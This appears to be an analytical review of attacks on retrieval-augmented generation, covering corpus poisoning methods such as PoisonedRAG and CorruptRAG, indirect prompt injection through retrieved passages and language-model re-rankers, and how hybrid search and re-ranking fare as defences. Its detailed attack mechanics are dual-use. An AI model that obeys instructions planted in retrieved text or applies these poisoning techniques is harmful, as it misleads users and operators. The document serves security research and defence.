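# How the architecture of a retrieval-augmented generation system changes its attack surface

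## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and how is the simplest version attacked?

In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a search component fetches documents in response to a question, and a language model uses them to answer it. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A language model on its own is limited to what was in its training data, and it tends to produce plausible-sounding answers when that data doesn't cover a question. RAG reduces both problems without retraining, because the operator can add documents to the collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the applications of RAG.

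RAG is useful because adding a document can change the system's answers, but this also means that anyone who can add a document can change the answers without touching the model or the user's question. How hard this is depends on the steps between the document and the answer. The simplest design, basic RAG, only runs one vector search, places the top results in the prompt and generates one answer.

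### One question through basic RAG

A common example in the attack literature is the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, the operator prepares the corpus, the collection of documents the system can search. The operator first cuts the documents into passages, a step called chunking. Each passage should be short enough that its main point isn't buried but long enough to keep the context it needs to make sense. An embedding model, which is a neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

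The question goes through an embedding model too. The retriever, the component that scores passages against a query and returns the best, compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Some systems skip the division and use the dot product q · d alone, so doubling the length of a passage's vector doubles its score.

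The retriever passes on the K highest-scoring passages, called the top-K. Experiments usually set K to five. At that setting, with Natural Questions, a research dataset of real Google searches, the retriever selects five of the 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages in the corpus. The system puts those five into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the supplied text. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, returns "Sam Altman".

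No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. Cosine similarity measures how related a passage is to the question, and a false statement about OpenAI's chief executive can be just as related as a true one. A plain prompt also doesn't show who wrote each passage or who could have edited it.

### Who attacks, and for what

The most studied attacker can add or alter documents. This may be an insider with write access to a company's files, or someone who edits Wikipedia, posts fake news or runs a website that the system's crawler visits. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and the attacks need only a few malicious documents.

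An ordinary user usually cannot plant anything but can ask questions that extract information. A user may try to establish whether a particular record is in the corpus (membership inference) or get the system to repeat its documents. The third possible attacker supplies a component. A retriever can contain a hidden rule that favours certain passages whenever a trigger word appears in the question, and a tampered generator can leak the text it reads. Zou and colleagues think it is hard for an attacker to become a supplier when the operator takes its models from a large technology company. This seems right for well-known companies, but less so for an embedding model from an unknown uploader.

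Attackers in these positions pursue three aims. They may want the system to give wrong answers, either to one chosen question or to every question about a topic. They may want it to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Or they may want it to disclose documents that it should use but not reveal. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps these aims onto the classical security properties of integrity, availability and confidentiality, respectively. People who can plant documents mostly pursue the first two aims, and users the third. A component supplier could attempt any of them.

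Most of what is known about how RAG systems fail concerns poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters documents so that the system retrieves them and is misled. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected up to April 2026, 42 cover attacks that begin with poisoning, 16 cover attacks that extract private knowledge, and only five cover attacks that manipulate the query, the ranking or the retriever itself.

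### Two conditions for a poisoned document

The standard analysis of poisoning comes from Zou and colleagues. Take a target question Q, a false answer R that the attacker has chosen, and a corpus D. Write E(Q; D) for the top-K passages that the retriever returns. A planted text P has to meet two conditions:

P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ {P}) (the retrieval condition)

LLM(Q; P) = R (the generation condition)

The first requires P to be among the K highest-scoring passages, since a text that never reaches the prompt cannot affect the answer. The second requires the generator to answer R when P is the only passage in the prompt. This is a stand-in for what the attacker actually needs, because P will normally share the prompt with other passages. A text that produces R alone is more likely to produce it alongside other passages, but whether it does depends a good deal on what those passages are.

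The two conditions can conflict. For example, a copy of the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. The PoisonedRAG attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. An attacker who cannot inspect the retriever (the black-box case) uses the question itself as the first piece. An attacker who can inspect it (the white-box case) tunes that piece so that the retriever scores it still higher. A language model writes the second piece, a short passage that presents the false answer as fact. The standard attack plants five of these combined texts for each question.

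Zou and colleagues then took the attack apart, which is the best evidence that both conditions matter. They used 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, and counted an attack as successful when the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. Copies of the question alone filled every retrieved slot and succeeded 3% of the time. Text that an optimiser had tuned purely to steer the generator never got retrieved, and succeeded 2% of the time. The false passages without their retrieval piece took about half the slots and reached 69%. With both pieces the black-box attack reached 97%. (The attack success rate, here and elsewhere, is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the intended result.)

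A separate retrieval piece is not always necessary. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the false passages reached 100% without one. A passage that asserts a wrong answer to a question often resembles the question anyway.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts and retrieved five. On Natural Questions, the planted texts filled 96% of the slots, or 4.8 out of five on average. The generation condition assumes that P is the only text in the context, and here the context was almost entirely planted text. The 97% attack success rate therefore shows that a generator follows its context when nearly all the retrieved texts agree.

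### One document instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that flooding the results is resource-intensive and easy to notice. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined in an unpoisoned system, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. Five planted texts easily outnumber those passages, but two or three would be enough where only one or two passages support the correct answer.

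Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses only one planted document per question. Like PoisonedRAG, it meets the retrieval condition by using the question's own wording, but it differs in how it counters the legitimate passages retrieved alongside the planted one. The planted text states the correct answer, describes the sources that give it as outdated, and claims that newer data support the attacker's answer. A legitimate passage that contradicts the planted text then seems outdated. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

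The attack has two variants. CorruptRAG-AS fills a fixed template, and CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the result as ordinary prose. The rewritten text is less formulaic and can also affect answers to related questions. In the paper's example, an attacker plants a text to corrupt the answer to "What century do we live in?" The template version leaves a related yes-or-no question about the 19th century unaffected, but the rewritten version can mislead the system on such questions because it states a false fact about the world.

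In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the bare claim that an answer is outdated with a story in which invented events explain why the old answer no longer holds and several invented authorities agree on the new one. With one planted document per question, they report success rates of 61% to 91%, depending on the dataset and the model, as judged by a language model. But the main experiments searched very small corpora. The index for Natural Questions, the dataset where success reached 91%, held only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the passages were poisoned. Success was 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches for which the index held 9,139 clean passages. The datasets also differ in other ways, so corpus size may not fully explain the gap, but we can't infer much from either result about a search over millions of passages.

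### False content and planted instructions

These attacks all plant false claims, which work because the generator treats retrieved text as evidence. A planted document can also carry instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in content that the system will retrieve, and the model follows it as if it came from its user or operator. This works because the prompt has no firm boundary between instructions and text that the model should only read.

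An injected instruction is delivered the same way as a false claim, so it must still meet the retrieval condition. A false claim changes what the model reports about the world, whereas an instruction can also make the model refuse, repeat private text or, where the system has tools, take an action. Instructions are easier to detect, however, because text addressed to a language model looks out of place in an encyclopaedia article. Zou and colleagues point to earlier work that detects such text reliably with few false alarms. A filter could catch a fluent false sentence only by recognising that it is false, and a system with a filter that could do this would have little need for retrieval.

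CorruptRAG is a borderline case between a claim and an instruction. Its text is phrased as a claim about which of the other passages to believe, so it partly functions as an instruction but lacks the wording that makes instructions recognizable.

### What a common benchmark found

Papers on these attacks use different models, corpora and success criteria, which makes their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common benchmark, RAG Security Bench, with 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks aim to produce a chosen wrong answer, three to make the model refuse particular questions, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. Each type of attack is tested on 100 questions. The default system is basic RAG with Contriever, a publicly available embedding-based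 retriever, which ranks passages by cosine similarity and returns the top five. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generates the answers and also judges whether each attack succeeded. The attacks were also tested on more elaborate RAG designs. The prompt calls for a final answer with no explanation, so the model has little room to report that its sources disagree.

On Natural Questions, the unattacked system answered 82% of the target questions correctly. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of them and reduced correct answers to 27%, while CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 88% and reduced correct answers to 4%. Planted instructions succeeded on 94%. This reverses the order in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, where instructions succeeded 62% of the time and false content 97%. Retrieval explains part of the reversal, because the benchmark's planted instructions filled more of the slots (91% against 73%).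 The change of generator may explain some of the rest.

PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped from 97% to 62% even though its texts were retrieved as often as before. Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly, but the benchmark team found that the success rate depends a lot on which model writes the poisoned texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them and the victim system's generator stayed the same, success rose to 84%. GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a convincing falsehood within the allowed number of tries.

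The similarity measure can matter even more. Phantom, a trigger-based refusal attack, never succeeded on Natural Questions under cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time under the dot product, which lets an attacker raise a document's score by making its vector longer.

The 88% for CorruptRAG-AK appears to come from planting five texts per question rather than from the one-document attack. The benchmark reports retrieval as an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are poison with the share of poison that gets retrieved. With five passages retrieved, one planted text can score at most 0.33, and only five planted texts per question can produce the reported 0.95. The comparison between the two attacks is fair because both had the same budget, but the benchmark does not show that a single document achieves 88%. The two papers also share five authors, so the attack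 that performed well was developed largely by the people who tested it.

### How the rest of the corpus changes the result

In the benchmark's most consequential experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the attack and the system the same but added correct passages to the corpus, either five or 30 for each target question. GPT-4o-mini wrote these passages, and each began with the question so that it would compete with the planted texts for retrieval. The slot counts below follow from the reported F1 scores, given five planted texts and five retrieved passages.

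| Correct passages added per question | PoisonedRAG (black-box): success | Poisoned slots out of five | CorruptRAG-AK: success | Poisoned slots out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 4.8 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 11% | 2.4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.9 |

Much of the fall occurred because fewer poisoned texts were retrieved. With 30 correct passages in competition, the average prompt held about one poisoned text, and many must have held none. In the middle row, poisoned texts still filled nearly half the slots, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 11% of questions. In the earlier experiments by Zou and colleagues, false passages with the same share of the slots succeeded on 69%. The models differed, so the comparison is not clean, but the natural explanation is that the other passages made the difference. In the original corpus, most of them did not settle the question, while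 in the enlarged corpus they gave the correct answer.

CorruptRAG-AK held fewer slots in that row but succeeded more than four times as often. This is good evidence for its central idea, that a text explaining away the honest passages keeps much of its effect when they are present.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding correct text to a corpus could serve as a simple, passive layer of defence. This looks doubtful in practice, because the operator would have to guess which questions will be attacked, and genuine documents do not open with the exact wording of a future query. An attacker could also respond by planting more documents. The experiment does show that exposure varies from question to question within one system. An attacker can easily overturn a fact that appears once or twice in the corpus, but not one that many documents repeat. This is a problem because people most need retrieval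 for obscure facts.

The result also limits any comparison between RAG designs. Adding correct passages changed PoisonedRAG's success by 59 percentage points and CorruptRAG-AK's by 68, with no change to the architecture. If one team tests a new design on a dense corpus and another tests basic RAG on a sparse one, the difference between their figures may come entirely from the corpora. Even within a single study, a dense corpus can make it hard to see what a design does. On the densest version of Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on between 0% and 6% of the 100 questions in every design that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the best and worst designs differed by only six questions. The sparse corpus has the opposite drawback, since a component meant to prefer good passages over bad can do little when almost every passage it receives is bad.

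A difference between two designs is therefore informative only when the same study used the same corpus, generator, number of planted texts and success criterion for both, and when the corpus made either outcome possible. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Where later designs add a component

Many deployed systems have moved beyond basic RAG. Mu and colleagues describe a second ranking step as part of the normal workflow and say that combining keyword and vector search is the mainstream approach. The designs differ in where they add something between the question and the answer.

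In query rewriting, a language model rephrases the question or splits it up before the search, so the retriever works from wording that the attacker may not have seen. Other designs change the index. Hybrid search keeps a keyword index alongside the vectors and merges the two rankings. GraphRAG retrieves from a graph of entities and relations that a language model has extracted from the corpus. Vector-graph retrieval uses a vector search to find starting points in a graph and follows the links from there.

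After the search, a re-ranker (a second, slower model) can reorder the retrieved documents. Corrective RAG grades the documents at the same stage and searches elsewhere if they look poor. Agentic RAG runs the whole process in a loop, in which a language model decides what to search for and when to stop searching.

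## Does adding keyword search to vector search keep poisoned documents out?

Operators adopt hybrid search, which merges a keyword ranking with a vector ranking, because the two searches make different mistakes. Vector search can match "chief executive" to "CEO", but it often does badly on subjects missing from its embedding model's training data. Keyword search handles unfamiliar subjects better, but it needs exact word matches, so a typo can make it miss a relevant document. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) measured the benefit of combining them with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. On Natural Questions, keyword search scored 0.382, vector search 0.505 and the better of two hybrids 0.542. On HotpotQA, keyword search scored 0.682, vector search 0.520 and the hybrid 0.699.

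In theory, hybrid search makes poisoning harder because a planted text has to do well in both keyword and vector search, which work on different principles. How much harder depends on how the attacker writes the text.

### How keyword search scores a passage

The usual keyword scoring function is BM25 (short for Best Matching 25). It adds up a contribution from each word t in the query q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · tf / (tf + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg))

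Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length, and avg is the average passage length in the corpus. The constant k₁ is usually between 1.2 and 2, and the constant b is usually between 0.5 and 0.8.

The factor idf(t), inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word t is. One common form is log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of a million passages, a word that occurs in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, while a word that occurs in 900,000 gets about 0.1. Nearly all of the score for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" therefore comes from "CEO" and "OpenAI".

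The remaining fraction grows as the word recurs but never reaches 1. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45, two give 0.63 and ten give 0.89. A word counts for less in a longer passage because the passage's length is in the denominator. If b is 0.75 and the passage is half the average length, one occurrence gives 0.57 instead of 0.45.

An attacker therefore gains little by repeating one word many times. A text that uses each of the question's rare words once already gets nearly half of the maximum score, and a short text gets more. A short planted text that includes the whole question contains all of these words. Like cosine similarity, BM25 does not measure whether a passage is true.

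### Two ways to merge the rankings

BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, whereas cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so simply adding them would let the keyword side dominate. A weighted sum avoids this by first rescaling each set of scores across the candidates for that question. In the standard method, min-max scaling, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

scaled(d) = (score(d) − min) / (max − min)

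hybrid(d) = α · vector(d) + (1 − α) · keyword(d)

The second line uses the scaled vector and keyword scores, and α is the weight on the vector score. When α = 1, the system uses only vector search.

The main alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each document's position in the two lists. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed this formula:

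RRF(d) = 1 / (60 + vector rank) + 1 / (60 + keyword rank)

The constant of 60 was chosen in a pilot experiment, where the exact value made little difference. It limits the influence of one outlying ranking by making first place worth less than 2% more than second, instead of twice as much.

Bruch and colleagues object that rank fusion discards useful information because it ignores how far one document outscores the next. Their weighted sum of scores had a higher nDCG than rank fusion on all nine datasets they tried. But discarding scores helps against an attacker. Where the system uses the dot product, an attacker can inflate a document's score by lengthening its vector. Under rank fusion, this can gain the document no more than first place in the vector list. In a weighted sum with min-max scaling, it also pushes every legitimate candidate's vector score towards 0, because the scale stretches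 to fit the inflated score.

### One planted text under each method

Suppose an attacker has tuned a text to the embedding model, so that it scores 0.95 on vector search but only 0.10 on keyword search. A legitimate passage scores 0.80 and 0.70. The attacker then adds the query's words to the planted text, which raises its keyword score to 0.80. Rank fusion also needs rank positions, and those in the table are plausible assumptions. The weighted sum uses equal weights (α = 0.5).

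| Text | Vector score and rank | Keyword score and rank | Weighted sum | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, tuned to vectors only | 0.95 (2nd) | 0.10 (40th) | 0.525 | 0.0261 |
| Honest, against that text | 0.80 (5th) | 0.70 (4th) | 0.750 | 0.0310 |
| Planted, with the query's words | 0.95 (2nd) | 0.80 (3rd) | 0.875 | 0.0320 |
| Honest, against that text | 0.80 (5th) | 0.70 (5th) | 0.750 | 0.0308 |

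Pure vector search ranks the planted text above the legitimate one from the start. Both hybrid searches rank the legitimate text higher at first, but they rank the planted text higher once it contains the query's words.

Rank fusion especially penalizes a text that ranks high in only one list. A document that ranks first in the vector search and does not appear in the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. Any document in the top 61 of both lists scores higher. But this keeps the planted text out of the top-K only if at least K other passages rank reasonably high in both searches. If few passages in the corpus contain the question's words, a planted text can reach the top-K with a poor keyword score.

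### Attacks tuned to the embedding model

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) provides the most direct test of hybrid search as a defence. Its corpus was 67,941 posts from the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange. Each attack plants two documents. The "sleeper" is mostly legitimate security advice, with phrases that connect it to the attacker's topic. The "trigger" contains the harmful instructions, such as how to switch off an authentication check. A gradient-guided optimiser changes words in both to adjust their positions in the embedding space.

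With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five for the target query in 19 of 50 attacks (38%), which Thornton calls co-retrieval. With a weighted sum of BM25 and vector scores, this happened in none of the 50, whether α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Thornton's explanation, as in the worked example, is that the optimiser brings the text closer to the query in meaning without choosing the query's words, so BM25 lowers its rank.

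Zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Co-retrieval is also a demanding criterion, because both documents must be retrieved. With vector search alone, at least one of the two appeared in 72% of attacks, and Thornton gives no matching figure for hybrid search. Retrieving one document matters if it is the trigger, which carries the harmful content. When Thornton gave five language models a context with both documents, between 47% and 93% of the outputs contained usable attack instructions, depending on the model. The sleeper alone never produced such instructions. Thornton did not test the trigger alone, so an attack that delivered only the trigger would count as a failure even though it might have worked.

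Thornton then optimised the documents for both searches at once and reports success rates of 20% to 44% against hybrid search. Comparing these rates with the 38% for vector search doesn't show whether hybrid search gives partial protection, because the figures measure different things. In the hybrid figures, an attack succeeds only if it achieves both co-retrieval and stealth, meaning that fewer than 30% of harmless queries retrieve the documents. With five harmless queries per scenario, at most one can retrieve them. The table shows the two criteria separately.

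| Attack | Search | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to vectors | Vector only | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned to vectors | Hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned to both searches | Hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |

On either criterion, the attack tuned to both searches did better against hybrid search than the original attack did against vector search. This doesn't show that hybrid search made the system weaker, because Thornton ran the tuned attack on a sample of 2,000 posts, about 3% of the corpus, where far fewer honest posts compete for the top five. The 25 runs also came from only five scenarios, and none used vector search alone for comparison.

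The effect of competition is clearer in a second corpus, FEVER, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Thornton ran 25 attacks, tuned only for vector search, on a 2,000-article sample. Both documents were in the top five every time, under hybrid search as well as vector search, so an attacker who only wanted the text in the prompt would have succeeded in all 25. Thornton still records 0% success, because harmless queries retrieved the documents too, and concludes that "the corpus itself is the defense". This is true only if someone is watching for documents that turn up too often.

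Thornton attributes the lack of stealth to the planted documents' security terms, which are unusual in an encyclopaedia. This probably also explains why hybrid search did not help. A small sample of Wikipedia contains little about bypassing a company's authentication system, so the planted documents would rank highly in both keyword and vector search even without tuning for keywords. Many legitimate posts on Security Stack Exchange, by contrast, use the same terms.

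Thornton also added keywords to the planted documents in 25 configurations, up to 15% of their text. None achieved co-retrieval under hybrid search, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Thornton's explanation is that keyword stuffing is easy to detect, but this would not stop the retriever from returning the documents. The documents in the successful joint attack contained essentially all of the query's keywords. The smaller corpus may account for part of the difference.

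The results need replication before anyone relies on the exact figures, because Thornton is an independent researcher working alone and the paper gives two different stealth rates for vector search across 50 attacks (62% and 48%). The recommendation to set α at 0.5 or below also looks weak, because the attack tuned to vectors failed just as completely at 0.7, and the joint attack succeeded least often there (20%, against 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3). Bruch and colleagues found that 0.8 worked well for search quality on the three datasets closest to their embedding model's training data, but Thornton tested no hybrid with a vector weight that high and did not measure how the weight affects search quality.

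### Attacks that already contain the question

Black-box PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG copy the question's wording into their planted texts, which helps those texts score very well in BM25 keyword search. *FlippedRAG* (2025) classes this copying as keyword stuffing, a trick website owners have long used to climb search rankings.

Newer attacks also target word overlap. *InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot know the user's exact phrasing, so its planted texts include the query's main keywords as well as a full version of the question. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write poisoned texts and rewards it for both keyword and embedding similarity. In *The RAG Paradox* (2025), the attacker alters existing documents but keeps as much of their vocabulary as possible, because heavy paraphrasing makes them harder to find with keyword search.

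Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how well copying a question into a planted text gets that text retrieved. They used 300 queries over 5,183 scientific documents (SciFact) and 323 over 3,633 medical ones (NFCorpus). For each query they planted five texts, some with only the question and others with the question followed by an injected instruction. They tested four retrievers: BM25; latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that builds vectors from patterns of word use; a hybrid that merged those two by rank fusion; and BGE-small, a modern neural embedding model, which they tested only on its own.

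Copying the question accounted for almost all of the damage to BM25. On SciFact, the planted texts cut its nDCG from 0.662 to 0.255 with or without the injected instruction. On NFCorpus, the instruction changed nDCG by only 0.004. The next table shows how often at least one of the five texts, with instructions attached, reached the top ten.

| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
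| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid (BM25 + LSA) | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% |

A single planted text was nearly as effective at getting retrieved. Under hybrid search, it reached the top ten for every SciFact query and 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. These figures cover only retrieval, since Sung and colleagues did not generate answers.

On NFCorpus, the hybrid let in planted texts for more queries than either of its two parts. Rank fusion favours documents that rank high in both lists, as a copy of the question usually does. This supports the suspicion that hybrid search may favour the simplest attacks. However, operators who add BM25 today usually add it to a neural model, not to LSA. BGE-small alone already let in planted texts for close to 100% of queries, so a hybrid could hardly do worse but could do somewhat better. Neither Thornton nor Sung and colleagues tested copied questions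 on a neural model both with and without BM25, which would settle the matter. The existing evidence shows that hybrid search does little to stop these attacks, but not that adding BM25 to a modern vector search makes them more effective.

The attacker does not need the exact question either. Sung and colleagues took the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight meaningful words and planted texts containing only two of those words, chosen at random. Under hybrid search, a planted text reached the top ten for 39.5% of these queries. With four words, about 40% of the meaningful words in an average query, the figure rose to 89.5%. NFCorpus queries are much shorter, averaging 2.5 meaningful words, so guessing two words often means guessing the whole query.

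### Why comparisons of keyword and vector search disagree

Other studies have compared BM25 with vector search instead of merging them, with mixed results. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) covered 432 configurations and found vector search generally more robust than BM25. *RAGuard* (2026) found the opposite on Natural Questions. At poisoning levels of 5% to 20%, no attack succeeded against BM25, while between 3% and 10% of attacks succeeded against vector search, although some of these rates come from as few as 33 queries. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) used 55 queries and found that attacks did somewhat better under vector search overall, but a single attack accounted for nearly all of the difference.

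The way each team wrote its planted texts probably explains much of this. The texts in the *RAGuard* experiments were rewrites of existing documents that changed the meaning but kept most of the original keywords. They contained no more of the question's words than the originals did, so BM25 had no basis for ranking them higher. A text that opens with the question has a large advantage over an ordinary document under BM25. The choice of attack can therefore make either kind of search look safer. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of retrievers for CorruptRAG covered three embedding models and no keyword search, so it doesn't show how much the copied question would help under BM25.

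With vector search alone, an attacker who can inspect the embedding model can tune a text to outrank one that merely copies the question. That tuning can lower the text's rank under hybrid search if it replaces the question's words with others. Copying the question still works, and it requires neither access to the model nor computation. Hybrid search therefore mainly hinders attacks that take expertise, while most people who could plant a document would use a simpler method.

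### Rejecting documents that look too much like the question

An obvious defense is to discard any document that repeats too much of the query. Sung and colleagues tested this on their hybrid by measuring the share of the query's words in each candidate, giving rare words more weight. Rejecting candidates that scored 95% or above removed every text that contained the full question. Without any attack, the filter reduced nDCG slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but roughly halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, because a legitimate document can easily contain all the words of a two-word query.

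The same threshold was much less effective against texts containing only four of the query's words, which still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact queries and 22% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering it to 40% stopped most of these texts, but nDCG without an attack fell below 0.1 on both datasets. Keyword search finds documents that share words with the query, so a strict limit on shared words removes the documents it is supposed to find.

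A defence that judges more than word overlap has to run after the first search. In the *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests, the strongest protection combined hybrid search with a re-ranker and a step that isolates passages from one another during generation.

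## What changes when a second model re-ranks the results?

Vector search is fast because the system computes every passage's vector before anyone asks a question. But this means the embedding model has to summarise each passage before the question is available. A re-ranker processes the question and the passage together, which usually makes its relevance scores more accurate. However, it has to run again on each passage for every question, which would be far too slow for a corpus of millions of passages.

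Systems with a re-ranker search in two stages. The retriever uses little compute to select n candidates, then the re-ranker reorders them and the best K go into the prompt. Experiments typically re-rank between 10 and 100 candidates. *SilentRetrieval*, which used a small re-ranker, puts the extra delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds.

### Scoring a passage or answering a prompt

The traditional re-ranker is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage as input and outputs a relevance score. Many newer systems instead use a general-purpose language model, which usually outputs text. Its prompt contains a ranking instruction, the question and one or more candidate passages. The four common formats differ in how many candidates the model processes at once.

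| Re-ranker | Passages read at once | Output | What a planted instruction can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | One | A score | Only its own passage's score, as ordinary text |
| Language model, pointwise | One | A label or score | Its own passage's score |
| Language model, pairwise | Two | The more relevant one | Every comparison that includes its passage |
| Language model, setwise | A few, often four | The most relevant one | Every set that includes its passage |
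| Language model, listwise | The whole list | A complete order | The whole order |

The choice of format depends mostly on how much computation each one requires. Ranking 100 candidates by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while a setwise ranker needs far fewer because it picks a winner from several passages each time. Pointwise scoring often requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

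The main security question is whether the second model only scores passages or also follows instructions in them. Suppose someone plants a passage about gardening that ends with an instruction to rank it first, and a user asks who runs OpenAI. A cross-encoder processes the instruction as more text to score, and it gives the passage a low score because none of it is about OpenAI. An attacker can still make a cross-encoder misjudge relevance. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) describes attacks that work on both retrievers and re-rankers by inserting the query or its keywords into an irrelevant passage, or an arbitrary sentence into a relevant one. These attacks change only the altered passage's score, because the cross-encoder scores each candidate separately.

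A language-model re-ranker is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, so it may follow the planted instruction instead of the operator's. The gardening passage can then rank above a passage that answers the question. In a listwise prompt, an attacker could also plant an instruction to rank a particular rival last. The main studies of these attacks measured only whether the attacked passage rose in the ranking, so it is unclear how well demoting a rival works.

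### How a passage at rank 40 reaches the prompt

A re-ranker splits the retrieval condition for a planted text into two:

1. The retriever places it in the top n.
2. The re-ranker places it in the top K of those n.

If n is 50 and K is 5, the first condition lets in ten times as many passages as a plain top-five search. The re-ranker then decides which of them the generator reads. The table gives invented scores for an example question, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The attacker has planted two texts. One is garbled wording tuned to the embedding model, and the other is a plain false statement written without knowing how the user would phrase the question.

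| Passage | Retriever's rank | Cross-encoder's score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: garbled, tuned text | 2nd | 0.06 | 48th |
| Honest: news report that names the CEO in passing | 4th | 0.71 | 4th |
| Honest: company profile that names the CEO | 12th | 0.96 | 1st |
| Planted: plain statement naming the wrong CEO | 40th | 0.94 | 2nd |

The re-ranker moves the false statement from rank 40, where it would never have reached the generator, to second place, and the garbled text drops out. As with hybrid search, the simpler attack reaches the generator and the one that took more skill fails.

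The larger pool also brings in the company profile, which a top-five search would have missed. This helps the defender. Zhang and colleagues found that false passages succeed much less often when the prompt also contains correct ones. The net effect therefore depends on the corpus. If no legitimate document answers the question directly, the planted passage may rank first with nothing in the prompt to contradict it.

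With a language-model re-ranker, the passage at rank 40 wouldn't have to answer the question if it had enough related wording to enter the top 50 and contained an instruction that the model followed.

### How much poison re-ranking removes

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, report the largest reductions. They ran several attacks against a system with only a retriever and a generator, then against one that also split documents into chunks and re-ranked them with a cross-encoder. An attack succeeded if the response matched the attacker's chosen answer. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator.

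| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG, tuned to retriever and generator together | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP, written for chunking and re-ranking | 93% | 92% |

Nie and colleagues added chunking and re-ranking at once, so the first three rows are weaker evidence for re-ranking than they appear. Chunking can break an attack by itself if the wording that gets a text retrieved ends up in one chunk and the false answer in another. At their smallest chunk size, 128 characters or roughly 20 words, the best-matching chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the query. This is surprising, and the figures need replication, because black-box PoisonedRAG texts open with the question itself, and a chunk containing little else should match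 the question very well.

CRCP, Nie and colleagues' own attack, makes each chunk a self-contained passage that discusses the question and gives the false answer. It also tunes the text to both a retriever and a substitute re-ranker. When the team removed the tuning to the re-ranker but kept the protection against chunking, the success rate fell from 92% to 56%. The re-ranker evidently stops some planted texts, but it barely lowers the success rate of an attacker who prepares for it.

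*SilentRetrieval* tested re-ranking separately and found a much smaller effect. A small cross-encoder reduced the share of queries with a planted passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and the best larger model reduced it to 68.4%. In the *POISONCRAFT* (2025) tests, a cross-encoder that kept only three documents removed weakly relevant planted texts, but planted texts tuned to match a range of embeddings often remained.

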